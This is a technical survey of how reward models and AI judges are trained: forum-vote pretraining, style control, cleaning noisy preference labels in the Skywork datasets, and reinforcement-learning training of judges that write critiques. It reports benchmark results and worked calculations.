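The first half of this account is well supported. One test measured how often the models chose the longer answer in held-out forum pairs, and how often they chose the one with more formatting marks. All the models favoured longer answers more than the voters did, but this tendency weakened with more data and with larger models. Early in training, accuracy was already 82% on pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57% where the shorter one had. The first figure then barely moved, while the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, so later training mostly taught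 the models when voters prefer a shorter answer.

For the second half, they needed to separate style from content in the test labels. Let D be the difference between a reward model's scores for the two answers. Let Z be a list of four style differences: length, and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. For each feature, Z compares the difference with the total, so answers of 300 and 100 tokens give (300 − 100)/(300 + 100) = 0.5, before a final normalisation. The combined score is

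R = αD + β·Z,

where α is one weight and β is a list of four. They chose the weights that gave the lowest Bradley-Terry loss on the test labels, then repeated the fit with β fixed at zero. The difference between the two losses is the part of the labels that style predicts and the reward model's scores do not. This procedure, called style control, lets every reward model make the best possible use of style, so that what remains of the difference between two models should mostly reflect content.

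Style control made a large difference on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, and the difference grew with more training and larger models, as the account predicts. It also revealed that the 72-billion-parameter model outperformed the 7-billion-parameter one, except on the GPT-4 labels.

But the loss still did not fall with more data, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. Style is an especially poor explanation for HelpSteer2, where the loss had also stalled but controlling for style changed almost nothing.

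Overconfidence probably doesn't explain the flat curves. They stayed flat even though the weight α rescales all the scores to the size that fits best, which should remove most of the effect of overconfidence on the loss. Without rescaling, that effect can be large, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge that agrees with 65% of the labels has an average loss of 0.65 when every pair has a score gap of 0.6, and 1.10 when every gap is 3.

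Some labels are wrong. One Chatbot Arena user asked for a proof or disproof of the claim that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The user voted for an answer that claimed to prove it. The other answer gave a correct counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. WorldPM scored the correct answer 2.6 points higher, which counts as a confident mistake on the test.

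Wang and colleagues also suspect conflicts over qualities other than style. Their model card, *WorldPM 72B*, describes a subjective score as an average over many dimensions, some of which improve with training while others get worse. HelpSteer2 has separate ratings for several dimensions, and the loss on its verbosity and complexity ratings did rise.

A best-of-N experiment supports this. Wang and colleagues had a small language model write 256 answers to each prompt and used WorldPM, at different stages of its training, to choose among them. WorldPM chose shorter answers as training went on, and two benchmarks that use AI judges gave different results for these choices. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge is told only to pick the best output from a human perspective, the 72-billion-parameter model's choices scored highest after only 600,000 training pairs. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told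 to look for concise answers, they kept improving until 10 million pairs. How much data helps can therefore depend on the judge's instructions.

### Forum votes as a starting point

A model trained on forum votes can then train on more carefully labelled pairs, as in the 2021 work. Wang and colleagues tried this with three datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (100,000) and RLHFlow (800,000). The table shows the judging accuracy of 72-billion-parameter models without and with the forum stage, in per cent with style control.

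| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes (PPE) | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Mathematics (PPE) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Coding (PPE) | 70.5 → 78.8 | 75.0 → 79.5 | 82.3 → 82.4 |
| Polished but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 72.8 → 77.7 | 73.7 → 77.8 | 87.8 → 86.2 |
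| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

The forum stage usually helped most when the later dataset was small. The three datasets also differ in other ways, so size may not be the reason, but the pattern agrees with the 2021 comparison of 500 and 5,000 pairs. When the later dataset had 800,000 pairs, several scores fell slightly. Safety tests showed no consistent benefit at any size, possibly because WorldPM became more likely to treat harmless questions that sound dangerous as harmful. The forum stage also lowered some scores for the 7-billion-parameter models. With HelpSteer2, for instance, accuracy on instruction-following fell from 58.8% to 57.3%.

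Adding 15 million forum pairs improved results on human votes by less than two points. Training on the 800,000 RLHFlow pairs without the forum stage also beat training on 15 million forum pairs and 7,000 expert pairs on four of the six tests in the table. The forum stage adds little for anyone who already has a large preference dataset. It is more useful for someone who can afford only a few thousand labels, especially if the questions have right or wrong answers. Much of the benefit came from the first 5 million forum pairs.

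The forum stage also helped when the reward models were used to train a language model. Wang and colleagues trained the same language model against each of two reward models, which differed only in whether they had started from WorldPM. On the company's own tests, starting from WorldPM raised the coding score from 56.6 to 64.5 and the creative-writing score from 73.5 to 78.1. Gains on public benchmarks were smaller.

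It may be possible to get similar benefits without votes. The reward models in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* first learned to tell whether two answers came from the same language model, and then trained on human rankings. The 7-billion-parameter version beat WorldPM-72B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, by an average of 5.8 points at predicting human rankings. But it compares each answer with a reference answer, a format the other reward models had not trained on, and a version without the pre-training was also competitive on this test. The pre-training mattered more when the reward model was used to train a language model. In one comparison, the language model's average score over 20 benchmarks was 63.2 with the pre-training, 60.8 without it and 60.5 with WorldPM. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes another approach, by Fan and colleagues,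 which trains a text reward model to prefer the real continuation of a web page to continuations taken from other pages.

### Later evidence on taste and length

No one seems to have independently repeated the 15-million-pair experiment, but other researchers have found the same weakness on subjective tests. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on preferences between pieces of writing after removing objective differences in quality. Scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely above chance, and models with 27 billion parameters did worse than ones with 7 billion. But generative reward models that reasoned first reached 81.8%, so the preferences were predictable.

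*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) compared seven reward models whose scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 59.0% to 84.1%. On subjective everyday tasks, all seven scored between 60.0% and 68.7%. The paper's explanation is that users disagree with each other.

Votes may still contain information that written instructions miss. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected real decisions about texts in seven fields, including votes on Stack Overflow and on Stack Exchange's mathematics site. They compared models given only each text's scores on written criteria with models also given the text. Adding the text improved predictions in every field, and written criteria accounted for community votes less well than for the choices of editors and prize juries. A prompted judge works from written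 criteria, so this is a reason to expect some benefit from training on votes. But these models were trained and tested on the same kind of decision, which is an easier task than WorldPM's.

WorldPM's resistance to long answers can also disappear in later training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces the style biases of preference models to their training data, and recommends adding pairs in which the answer with the favoured style is marked as worse. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned WorldPM-72B on pairs of empathetic replies in which the better reply was usually the longer one. It then chose correctly on 98% of test pairs from the same source. On replies written by a different language model, it chose correctly on 78%, while a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) scored 92%, even though Gemini had to choose correctly with the two replies shown in both orders. Gemini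 had helped to create the training data, which may have given it an advantage. When they used the fine-tuned WorldPM to train a chatbot, it rewarded length regardless of content, and within a few training steps the chatbot's replies had grown to the maximum length allowed.

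## Why cleaning preference data matters more than adding it

A team that wants a more accurate reward model can collect more preference pairs or clean the ones it has. The largest published comparison of the two is in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (July 2025), which appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. Skywork AI collected 40 million pairs and kept 26 million. In its tests, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement, while adding curated pairs kept raising the score.

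### Random and systematic label errors

Some public preference datasets contain many doubtful labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used software to flag probable labelling errors in five of them. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, whose labels come from Reddit votes. These aren't exact error rates, because such software also tends to flag pairs on which people disagree.

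Yet Aouad and colleagues and Shen and colleagues found that reversing about a third of the labels at random did limited damage. A short calculation shows why, and why real errors can do more. Suppose that, for some kind of pair, the label is wrong with probability ρ. The average Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the reward model gives the better answer a probability of 1 − ρ, which corresponds to a score gap of

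r(better) − r(worse) = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ).

If ρ is 0.3, the gap is 0.85, so the model still ranks the answers correctly but with less confidence. More data helps here because the errors average out, and Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels just require more samples. If ρ is 0.6, the gap is −0.41, so the model learns the wrong ranking, and more data of the same kind makes that ranking harder to correct.

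Errors seem to cluster in particular kinds of pair. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that people label consistently when one answer breaks an explicit instruction, but much less so when they must weigh practical help against empathy. Judgments of style are also prone to error. The reward models and prompted judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* disagreed with the human majority in 39% of evaluations, and in more than half of those about vague or jargon-filled answers. A dataset's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm its errors do, because most labels for some kinds of pair can be wrong even when the average is modest.

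### The 80,000-pair dataset of 2024

Skywork's researchers had already had some success with a small dataset in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). They started with about 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets. About 93% came from the Magpie collection, in which language models wrote the questions and answers, and the reward model ArmoRM chose the better answers. The researchers kept the 30% of mathematics and coding pairs with the highest average ArmoRM scores, and 10% of the rest. They also adjusted the scores to favour answers from stronger language models.

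They treated a safety dataset differently. Adding all of its adversarial pairs reduced general accuracy by more than it improved safety, so they kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already ranked correctly. This left about 80,000 pairs in total. The table shows the resulting RewardBench scores in per cent.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
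| 700,000 pairs (another team's mixture) | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| 378,000 pairs (before filtering) | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| 80,000 pairs (after filtering) | 92.5 | 93.8 |

Most of the improvement over the 700,000 pairs came from choosing different sources. Filtering added only 0.7 and 1.2 points, though with almost 80% less data.

RewardBench's maintainers then found that thousands of the training prompts overlapped with the test. Liu and colleagues removed nearly 5,000 pairs and retrained. The scores rose by about half a point, so the overlap probably hadn't inflated the original scores.

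More seriously, the high scores did not carry over to other tests. RM-Bench has a hard setting in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style. The retrained 27-billion-parameter model was right only 42% of the time in this setting, worse than guessing. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a smaller Gemma model trained on the same pairs also scored 42%, so the weakness probably comes from the data. A dataset can apparently be clean by the standard of one benchmark and still give a model a strong bias.

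### Stage 1: human labels as a guide

The 2025 dataset draws on more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of its pairs include prompts or answers written by language models. The Skywork team put every pair that already had a human label into Stage 1, which covered fewer than a million pairs, and left the rest for Stage 2.

Before labelling, language models wrote a short description of each pair. It gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, the qualities the user probably wanted, and a guideline for judging that particular pair. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, then checked some of the pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult language models on other questions, but had to make the final decision themselves.

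Each of these labels took ten seconds to five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total.

The starting point was the 80,000-pair dataset, after checking. The team then repeated three steps eight times:

1. **Train and test.** They trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, and tested it on the human-checked pairs.
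2. **Retrieve similar pairs.** For human-checked pairs that the reward model got wrong or was unsure about, they searched the unchecked pool for similar conversations with similar descriptions.
3. **Label the new pairs.** Language models labelled what the search had found, using human-checked examples as a guide.

The number of pairs to retrieve, k, depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred:

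k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5; otherwise k = 8(1 − p), rounded up.

For example, if p is 0.69, then 8 × 0.31 is 2.48, which rounds up to three, so the search returns three similar pairs. It would return only one if p were 0.95, and eight if the model had ranked the answers incorrectly. New labels therefore go mainly to the kinds of pair where the reward model is weak.

To label a new pair, the team looked for up to eight similar human-checked pairs and put them in the prompt with their labels. Several language models then judged the new pair, each more than once. The team shuffled the order of the answers to limit position bias, and combined each model's verdicts before combining the results across models. The early labelling models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Later ones, which had web search, included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025.

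### Stage 2: agreement between two reward models

Stage 2 covered tens of millions of pairs. Instead of new human labels, the team used two reward models, the most accurate one from Stage 1 and one trained only on human-checked pairs, which I'll call the human-label model.

A pair stayed in without relabelling if the Stage 1 model gave its existing label a probability above 0.5. Language models judged the other pairs again, with human-checked examples in the prompt as before. A further check kept a pair only if its original label agreed with the human-label model and with either the Stage 1 model or the language models. About 5 million pairs passed this check without new labelling.

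A reward model can still learn from pairs it already ranks correctly. A pair counts as correct if the model gives the preferred response a probability above 0.5, so many correctly ranked pairs are ones the model was unsure about. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a pair with a probability of 0.55 has nine times as much effect on the weights as a pair with a probability of 0.95.

To test the filter, the team had people judge samples of the pairs it kept and rejected. The judges agreed with the original label on 86% of the kept pairs and with the reversed label on 92% of the rejected pairs. When the two 2024 Skywork models were used as the filter, agreement was 71% and 60%.

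If those samples are representative of the 26 million kept pairs and the 14 million rejected ones, only about 59% of the original labels matched human judgment. Labels that poor would explain much of why adding uncurated pairs achieved so little. About 3.6 million of the kept labels would still conflict with human judgment.

### What each part of the pipeline added

The team measured the effect of curation using an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs. The table shows average benchmark scores during Stage 1, in per cent. Each reward model was trained on all the pairs accumulated up to that round.

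| Training pairs | Start | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Curated by models alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Curated with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Same, plus rejected pairs with labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The gap between curated and uncurated data widened in Stage 2. Another 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise the reward model's score above its starting point, while the curated data produced its largest gains. Pooling datasets didn't help either. Of the reward models trained separately on 39 popular public datasets, the best averaged 69.4%, while a model trained on all 39 together averaged 68.9%.

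More data still helps once the data are clean, but a small part of the curated data was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to overtake the previous best open reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (2024). The smaller model trained on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million. This is impressive for a model of that size, but it does not show that less data beat more, because INF-ORM was trained on a version of the 80,000-pair Skywork dataset, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). The quality of those 290,000 pairs also depended on a much larger effort to build the filters.

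A separate experiment on the first round compared ways of curating the same randomly chosen pairs. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Filtering by people added 2.3 points over the starting model. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples improved their curation by 0.9 points, which is less than people added but costs much less.

The gain from human labelling depended heavily on what the annotators had to work with. The same annotators worked on three comparable sets of pairs, starting from a reward model that averaged 71.0%. Their labels raised that average by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also saw the written descriptions, and by 3.2 under the full protocol, which added search engines and language models. The 0.4-point gain may be noise, since the three sets had produced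 reward models within 0.6 points of each other before curation, but the 3.2-point gain almost certainly isn't. Paying for human labels doesn't guarantee clean data if the annotators can't check the answers.

### Removing labels or reversing them

Reversing the labels of pairs that the filter rejects turns otherwise wasted data into training data, but it works only if the filter is very accurate. In the final Skywork models, it raised the average score from 85.8% to 88.6%.

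Suppose 70% of the original labels are right, the filter is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Label and filter are both right on 56% of pairs and both wrong on 6%, so if we keep only the pairs where they agree, about 90% of the kept labels are right. They disagree on the other 38%, made up of 24% where the label is wrong and 14% where it is right, so reversing these labels makes only 63% of them right. The experiments fit this reasoning. Adding reversed pairs raised the round-eight score by four points with human guidance, but by 0.3 points when models curated the data alone.

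*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods and found that removing suspect pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. Yeh and Li trained a language model (Llama 3 8B) directly on the cleaned pairs and scored its answers with a separate reward model. They did not measure judging accuracy. One method checked each label against the preferences of six public reward models. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs whose labels conflicted with most of those models raised the average score from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversing the labels lowered it to 3.2.

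Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the rejected pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Neither answer to such a prompt is worth learning from, whichever one is labeled as better.

Cleaning can also do harm. When Yeh and Li removed the HelpSteer2 pairs on which GPT-4o (May 2024) disagreed with the label, the score fell from 6.5 to 5.7. Removing pairs by majority vote was safer and improved the score on all four of their datasets.

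A less drastic option is to keep every pair but record how clear the preference was. *ResponseRank* (2025) measures this by how much annotators agree. On a dataset with four labels per pair, it matched the RewardBench score of ordinary Bradley-Terry training with about 30% fewer pairs. Annotators' response times are cheaper to collect but were useless as a signal of clarity.

### Learning from labels written by prompted models

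Human guidance was decisive, but people labelled well under 2% of the 26 million pairs. Most of the rest were labelled by language models or other automated methods. Even so, the best Skywork reward model averaged 88.6% on the benchmarks, against 86.0% for the combined judgments of the language models that labelled its data.

A student can outperform its teachers in this way because training averages over many labels. If a labeller is right on 75% of some kind of pair and its errors are random, the best-fitting score gap is ln 3, or about 1.1, in favour of the better answer. A reward model that learned this gap exactly would pick the better answer every time. Combining labellers helps for a similar reason: a majority of three independent labellers, each right 75% of the time, is right 84% of the time. But language models learn from much the same text, so their errors overlap and the benefit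 is smaller.

Averaging labels can't remove an error that most of them share, but human examples can help. The Skywork team had language models relabel the human-checked pairs. On their own, the models matched the human label on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human curation and retrieved examples, they reached 93% and 84%. People without language-model tools reached 81% and 76%, though the comparison is slightly unfair to them because the reference labels came from people who had such tools.

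Filtering removes many errors, but only where the label and the filter disagree. If the labelling models and both reward models favour confident-sounding answers, for instance, the filter will keep labels that wrongly rank the more confident answer higher.

Some errors come from the base model rather than the labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that differences in values between the Llama and Gemma base models carried over into the reward models trained on them, even when the source and amount of preference data were the same. The base model also affects accuracy. Trained on the same 26 million Skywork pairs, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8% and Qwen3 8B averaged 79.3%, a bigger difference than many of the gains from curation. *One Bias After Another* (2026) includes three Skywork-Reward-V2 models in its study of biases that persist in leading reward models.

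### Doubts about the size of the gain

The blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* questions what Skywork's benchmark scores show, arguing that the 2024 dataset showed the team was good at selecting public data that does well on a popular benchmark. It suggests that they may have done the same on a larger scale.

Some of the improvement may come from making the training data resemble the tests, even if nobody intended it. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide, and the team observes that benchmark pairs also tend to have clear preferences. A reward model trained this way could be less impressive on questions where reasonable people differ.

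Direct leakage seems a less likely explanation. The team removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt, and a later search for shorter overlaps in both prompts and answers found no real contamination. Llama 3.1 8B also averaged 40.9 on four tests of its answers when trained with these reward models, compared with 34.4 when trained with the larger 2024 Skywork model. This is good evidence that the reward models learned something from the curated data that is useful beyond the benchmarks, although it comes from the same team.

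Nobody appears to have repeated the whole pipeline independently, but other work supports parts of the conclusion. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench from just over 40,000 human-labelled samples. Skywork's researchers got 70.4% and 62.7% when they trained on the same dataset, presumably because they used a different base model or training method. Scores from different teams are therefore unreliable for ranking datasets, and comparisons within one team's experiments deserve more weight.

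*WildReward* (2026) offers a possible alternative to curated pairs. Its reward models learn from the feedback users give in ordinary chatbot conversations, with no human-annotated preference pairs. They perform about as well as, or better than, the conventional reward models in the comparison, which include the 2024 Skywork models. User feedback is plentiful, so it could make adding data attractive again, but the researchers lacked the computing power to test how far the gains continue as data is added.

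## Training judges that reason before they decide

A scalar reward model starts at chance accuracy because its score head is new. It has to learn to judge entirely from preference pairs, and Gao and colleagues found that it needed about 2,000 of them to do much better than chance. A generative reward model keeps the language model's original last layer and writes its verdict, so it starts with the accuracy it already had as a prompted judge. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) picks the better answer on 85% of RewardBench pairs with no training as a judge. Preference data only have to improve on that accuracy, and a few thousand examples can be enough.

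### Critiques first, then verdicts

Developers usually train these judges in two stages. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5 models (2024) of 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the first stage, they gave a stronger model (OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) about 8,700 preference pairs with their labels and had it write critiques explaining why the labelled winner was better. They then fine-tuned the smaller models to reproduce these critiques. The loss is the usual one for language models, the sum of −ln P(token) over every token of the critique and verdict.

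A model can learn to imitate critiques without judging well, so the second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes its own critiques but is rewarded only for its verdict, receiving +1 if it matches the preference label and −1 if it doesn't. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the model close to its version from before this stage. Following its prompt, the model classifies each question as reasoning or ordinary chat. It solves reasoning questions itself before comparing the answers. For chat, it first writes a rubric, which is a short list of weighted criteria.

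One of the paper's case studies can illustrate a training step. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms, while answer B is a shorter list with explanations. B is labeled as the preferred answer.

1. **Sample.** The model judges the pair several times, with some randomness. One judgment gives accuracy a weight of 40%, finds that some of A's symptoms are not typical, and picks B. Another praises A for being relevant and well organised, and picks A. Suppose that six of eight judgments pick B.
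2. **Reward.** Software extracts the verdicts and compares them with the label. Six judgments get +1 and two get −1.
3. **Compare.** The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each right judgment gets 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73.
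4. **Update.** The algorithm makes every token of the right judgments more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the critique is sound. In the case study, RM-R1 picks B partly because it treats vision loss as not typical of sickle-cell disease, although eye damage is a well-known complication. Picking B would still have earned the full reward in training.

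If all eight judgments had been right, or all eight wrong, every reward would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the pair. The model therefore learns only from pairs for which some of its judgments are right and others wrong, and a large dataset may contain few of these.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, filtered out some of the useless pairs before reinforcement learning. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, is built on Gemma 2 27B (2024). It writes its own principles for each question, then a critique, and then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. In the first stage, they had models judge each example several times in this way, discarded the wrong judgments, and dropped examples that the models judged correctly every time. For hard examples they could add the correct answer to the prompt, but the models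 sometimes used it as a shortcut in their critiques, especially on reasoning questions.

Meta trained J1 directly with reinforcement learning, without the written critiques or any human labels. Whitehouse and colleagues built 22,000 pairs of answers in which they knew the better one in advance. For chat questions, a language model altered the question and answered the new version, which gave a plausible but worse answer to the original. For mathematics, the worse answer reached the wrong result.

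J1's training also targets position bias. It presents each pair in both orders, and one version rewards the model only if it is right both times. On the correctness half of PPE, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model changed its verdict on 44% of pairs when the order changed. Training on both orders reduced this to 37%, and the stricter reward reduced it to 29%. Accuracy in a single order hardly changed (59.2% and 58.4%), so testing each pair in only one order would have missed the improvement.

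Reinforcement learning seems to improve judges more than training on critiques does. On RewardBench, it raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy from 85.8% to 89.5%. Adding instructions about rubrics and question types brought it to 90.8%, and training on critiques before reinforcement learning brought it to 91.4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but in their results it supplied about two-thirds of the gain. For DeepSeek-GRM, the two stages were about equally useful. Either one alone raised the average over four tests from 66.1% to just under 69%, and both together raised it to 69.9%.

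### How many examples a generative judge needs

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model to give verdicts without critiques. Its average over three benchmarks was 76.6% with about 9,000 training examples and 77.4% with the full dataset of under 100,000. Adding critiques to the same 9,000 examples helped more than adding the extra labels, raising the average to 79.2%. The full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning on the rest of the data, reached 81.2%.

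*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) needed even less data. It splits the job between two models, both built on Qwen3-8B (2025). A rubric generator reads the question and both answers and writes a few rules for judging them, and a judge applies the rules. The researchers made training examples with a much larger Qwen3 model, which analysed each answer, quoting passages as evidence, and turned the differences into a short rubric. They kept a rubric only if a model that followed it reached the labelled verdict.

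When paired with an untrained judge, a rubric generator averaged 85.6% accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB after training on 1,000 examples, and 86.0% after training on 12,000. Fine-tuning the judge as well improved its accuracy up to about 3,000 examples, but tests with up to 20,000 showed little further gain.

The quality of the rubrics mattered far more than their number. Qwen3-8B scored 76.4% when it judged with no rubric. Its score rose to 79.0% with rubrics from a generator trained on examples that the larger model wrote in one step, without first analysing the answers. With the full method it reached 85.8%, and fine-tuning the judge added another 1.2 points.

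In one example of how the rubrics help, a user asked for an executive summary of a company. One answer was a complete short paragraph, and the other was a long, heavily formatted report that broke off in mid-sentence. Without a rubric, Qwen3-8B preferred the report. The generator then wrote two rules requiring the summary to be complete and to have no headings or bullet points that the user hadn't asked for. With these rules in its prompt, Qwen3-8B chose the paragraph. The generator sees both answers before it writes the rules, so it has probably already done much of the judging. The small datasets also took more compute to produce than their size suggests, because a model with 235 billion parameters wrote the examples.

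Two other projects instead collected millions of judgments. Vu, Krishna and colleagues at Google gathered 5.3 million human judgments from 102 tasks to train a judge called FLAMe (*Foundational Autoraters*, 2024). This training raised the RewardBench accuracy of PaLM 2 24B (2023) from 62.9% to 86.0%, level with the January 2024 version of GPT-4.

But FLAMe did not need most of those judgments. It trained for 30,000 steps of 32 examples, or about 960,000 in all. A version with a better-chosen mixture trained for 5,000 steps of 8 examples, or about 40,000, and scored 87.0%. Training the original FLAMe for another 50 steps (400 examples) on four selected datasets raised its score to 87.8%. The 87.0% somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, since Vu and colleagues chose the mixture by measuring how each dataset affected RewardBench scores. Even so, these results give little reason to think that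 a judge needs millions of examples.

Salesforce used 2.5 million examples to train its FARE judges. About a third were comparisons between two answers, and the rest covered tasks such as finding the first wrong step in a proof or checking an answer against a reference. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had the model judge each example four times, kept one correct judgment if there was one, fine-tuned the model on it, and repeated the process with the updated model on new examples. Their scaling curve shows how consistently the judges kept the same verdict when the answers swapped places, not how accurate they were. During training, average consistency on five tests rose from 73% to 82% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 78% to 83% for the 20-billion-parameter one.

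A small amount of data from a relevant task can help almost as much as a large amount of general data. The 2.5 million examples improved the larger model by 11.7 points at judging the quality of software tests, and a further 15,000 coding pairs added 10.5 points.

### Buying accuracy with more verdicts

A judge that writes out its reasoning often reasons differently each time it compares the same pair of responses. Developers can therefore sample several verdicts and take a majority vote, which lets them spend money on running the judge more times instead of on more training data. A scalar reward model gives the same score every time, so running it repeatedly doesn't help.

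Using 32 votes instead of one verdict modestly raised J1's accuracy on PPE, from 69.6% to 70.4% for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 59.8% to 61.3% for the smaller one. The smaller model's judgments settled at around 500 tokens each during training, so 32 votes take about 16,000 tokens per pair, or 32,000 if the evaluator judges each pair in both orders.

DeepSeek-GRM appears to gain more, but how much depends on the baseline. The judge adds up the scores from each sample, which also helps break ties between answers that both get, for example, a 7.

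| Verdicts sampled | Adding up all the scores | Adding up the better half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The figures are average accuracies in per cent over the same four tests. Going from 1 sample to 8 adds 2.7 points, while going from 8 to 32 adds only 0.4. However, the single-sample score of 67.9% comes from random sampling. If the model always picks its most likely next token, a single judgment scores 69.9%, and voting over 32 samples improves on that by only 1.1 points.

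Like averaging over training labels, voting removes random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose a judge has an 85% chance of being right on each of 70% of the pairs, and a 35% chance on each of the rest. A single verdict would be right 70% of the time (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35). A very large vote would always be right on the first group and always wrong on the second, so it would also score 70%. On one set of coding questions, taking 32 votes even lowered the accuracy of the larger FARE judge from 59.3% to 57.3%, although voting raised its accuracy by up to 3.3 points on other subjects.

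The last column of the table shows a way around this. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a second, scalar reward model to predict whether a critique had led to the right verdict, and counted only the verdicts from the half of the samples it rated highest. Taking just the verdict of the top-rated critique among 32 scored 71.5%, slightly better than counting all 32. More training data and more votes work best together here, because the second model has to learn from examples of good and bad critiques.

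Generating even one written critique is not always worth the extra computation. FARE's 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 66.0% on five tests when it wrote a critique and 69.2% when it gave only a verdict. Dropping the reasoning from FARE's larger judge made little difference when it compared answers, but lowered its score for finding errors in mathematical steps from 84 to 73.

A judge's speed matters most in reinforcement learning, where it may have to score hundreds of thousands of answers. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts with a 1.7-billion-parameter model fitted with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. Judging took 25 hours with written verdicts and 2.3 hours with the probe, though some of that difference must come from the smaller model. The probe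 learned from 500 labelled responses, at a cost of about $2.43, yet the language model trained with it scored higher on a science test than the one trained with written verdicts (0.643 against 0.594).

### When training adds little

The clearest evidence comes from testing the same model before and after it trains as a judge. The table shows accuracy in per cent. On JudgeBench, a verdict counts as correct only if the model reaches it in both orders of the two responses.

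| Judge and starting model | Training examples | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1, from Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 22,000 | 56.4 → 60.3 | 54.7 → 59.2 | 54.0 → 73.4 | 32.3 → 42.0 |
| J1, from Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 22,000 | 65.9 → 66.3 | 65.7 → 72.9 | 69.5 → 82.7 | 48.6 → 60.0 |
| FARE, from a lightly tuned Qwen3-8B-Base (2025) | 2.5 million | – | 60.5 → 63.8 | 78.1 → 79.2 | 48.3 → 55.7 |
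| FARE, from gpt-oss-20B (2025) | 2.5 million | – | 71.7 → 74.4 | 89.9 → 90.5 | 59.4 → 64.3 |

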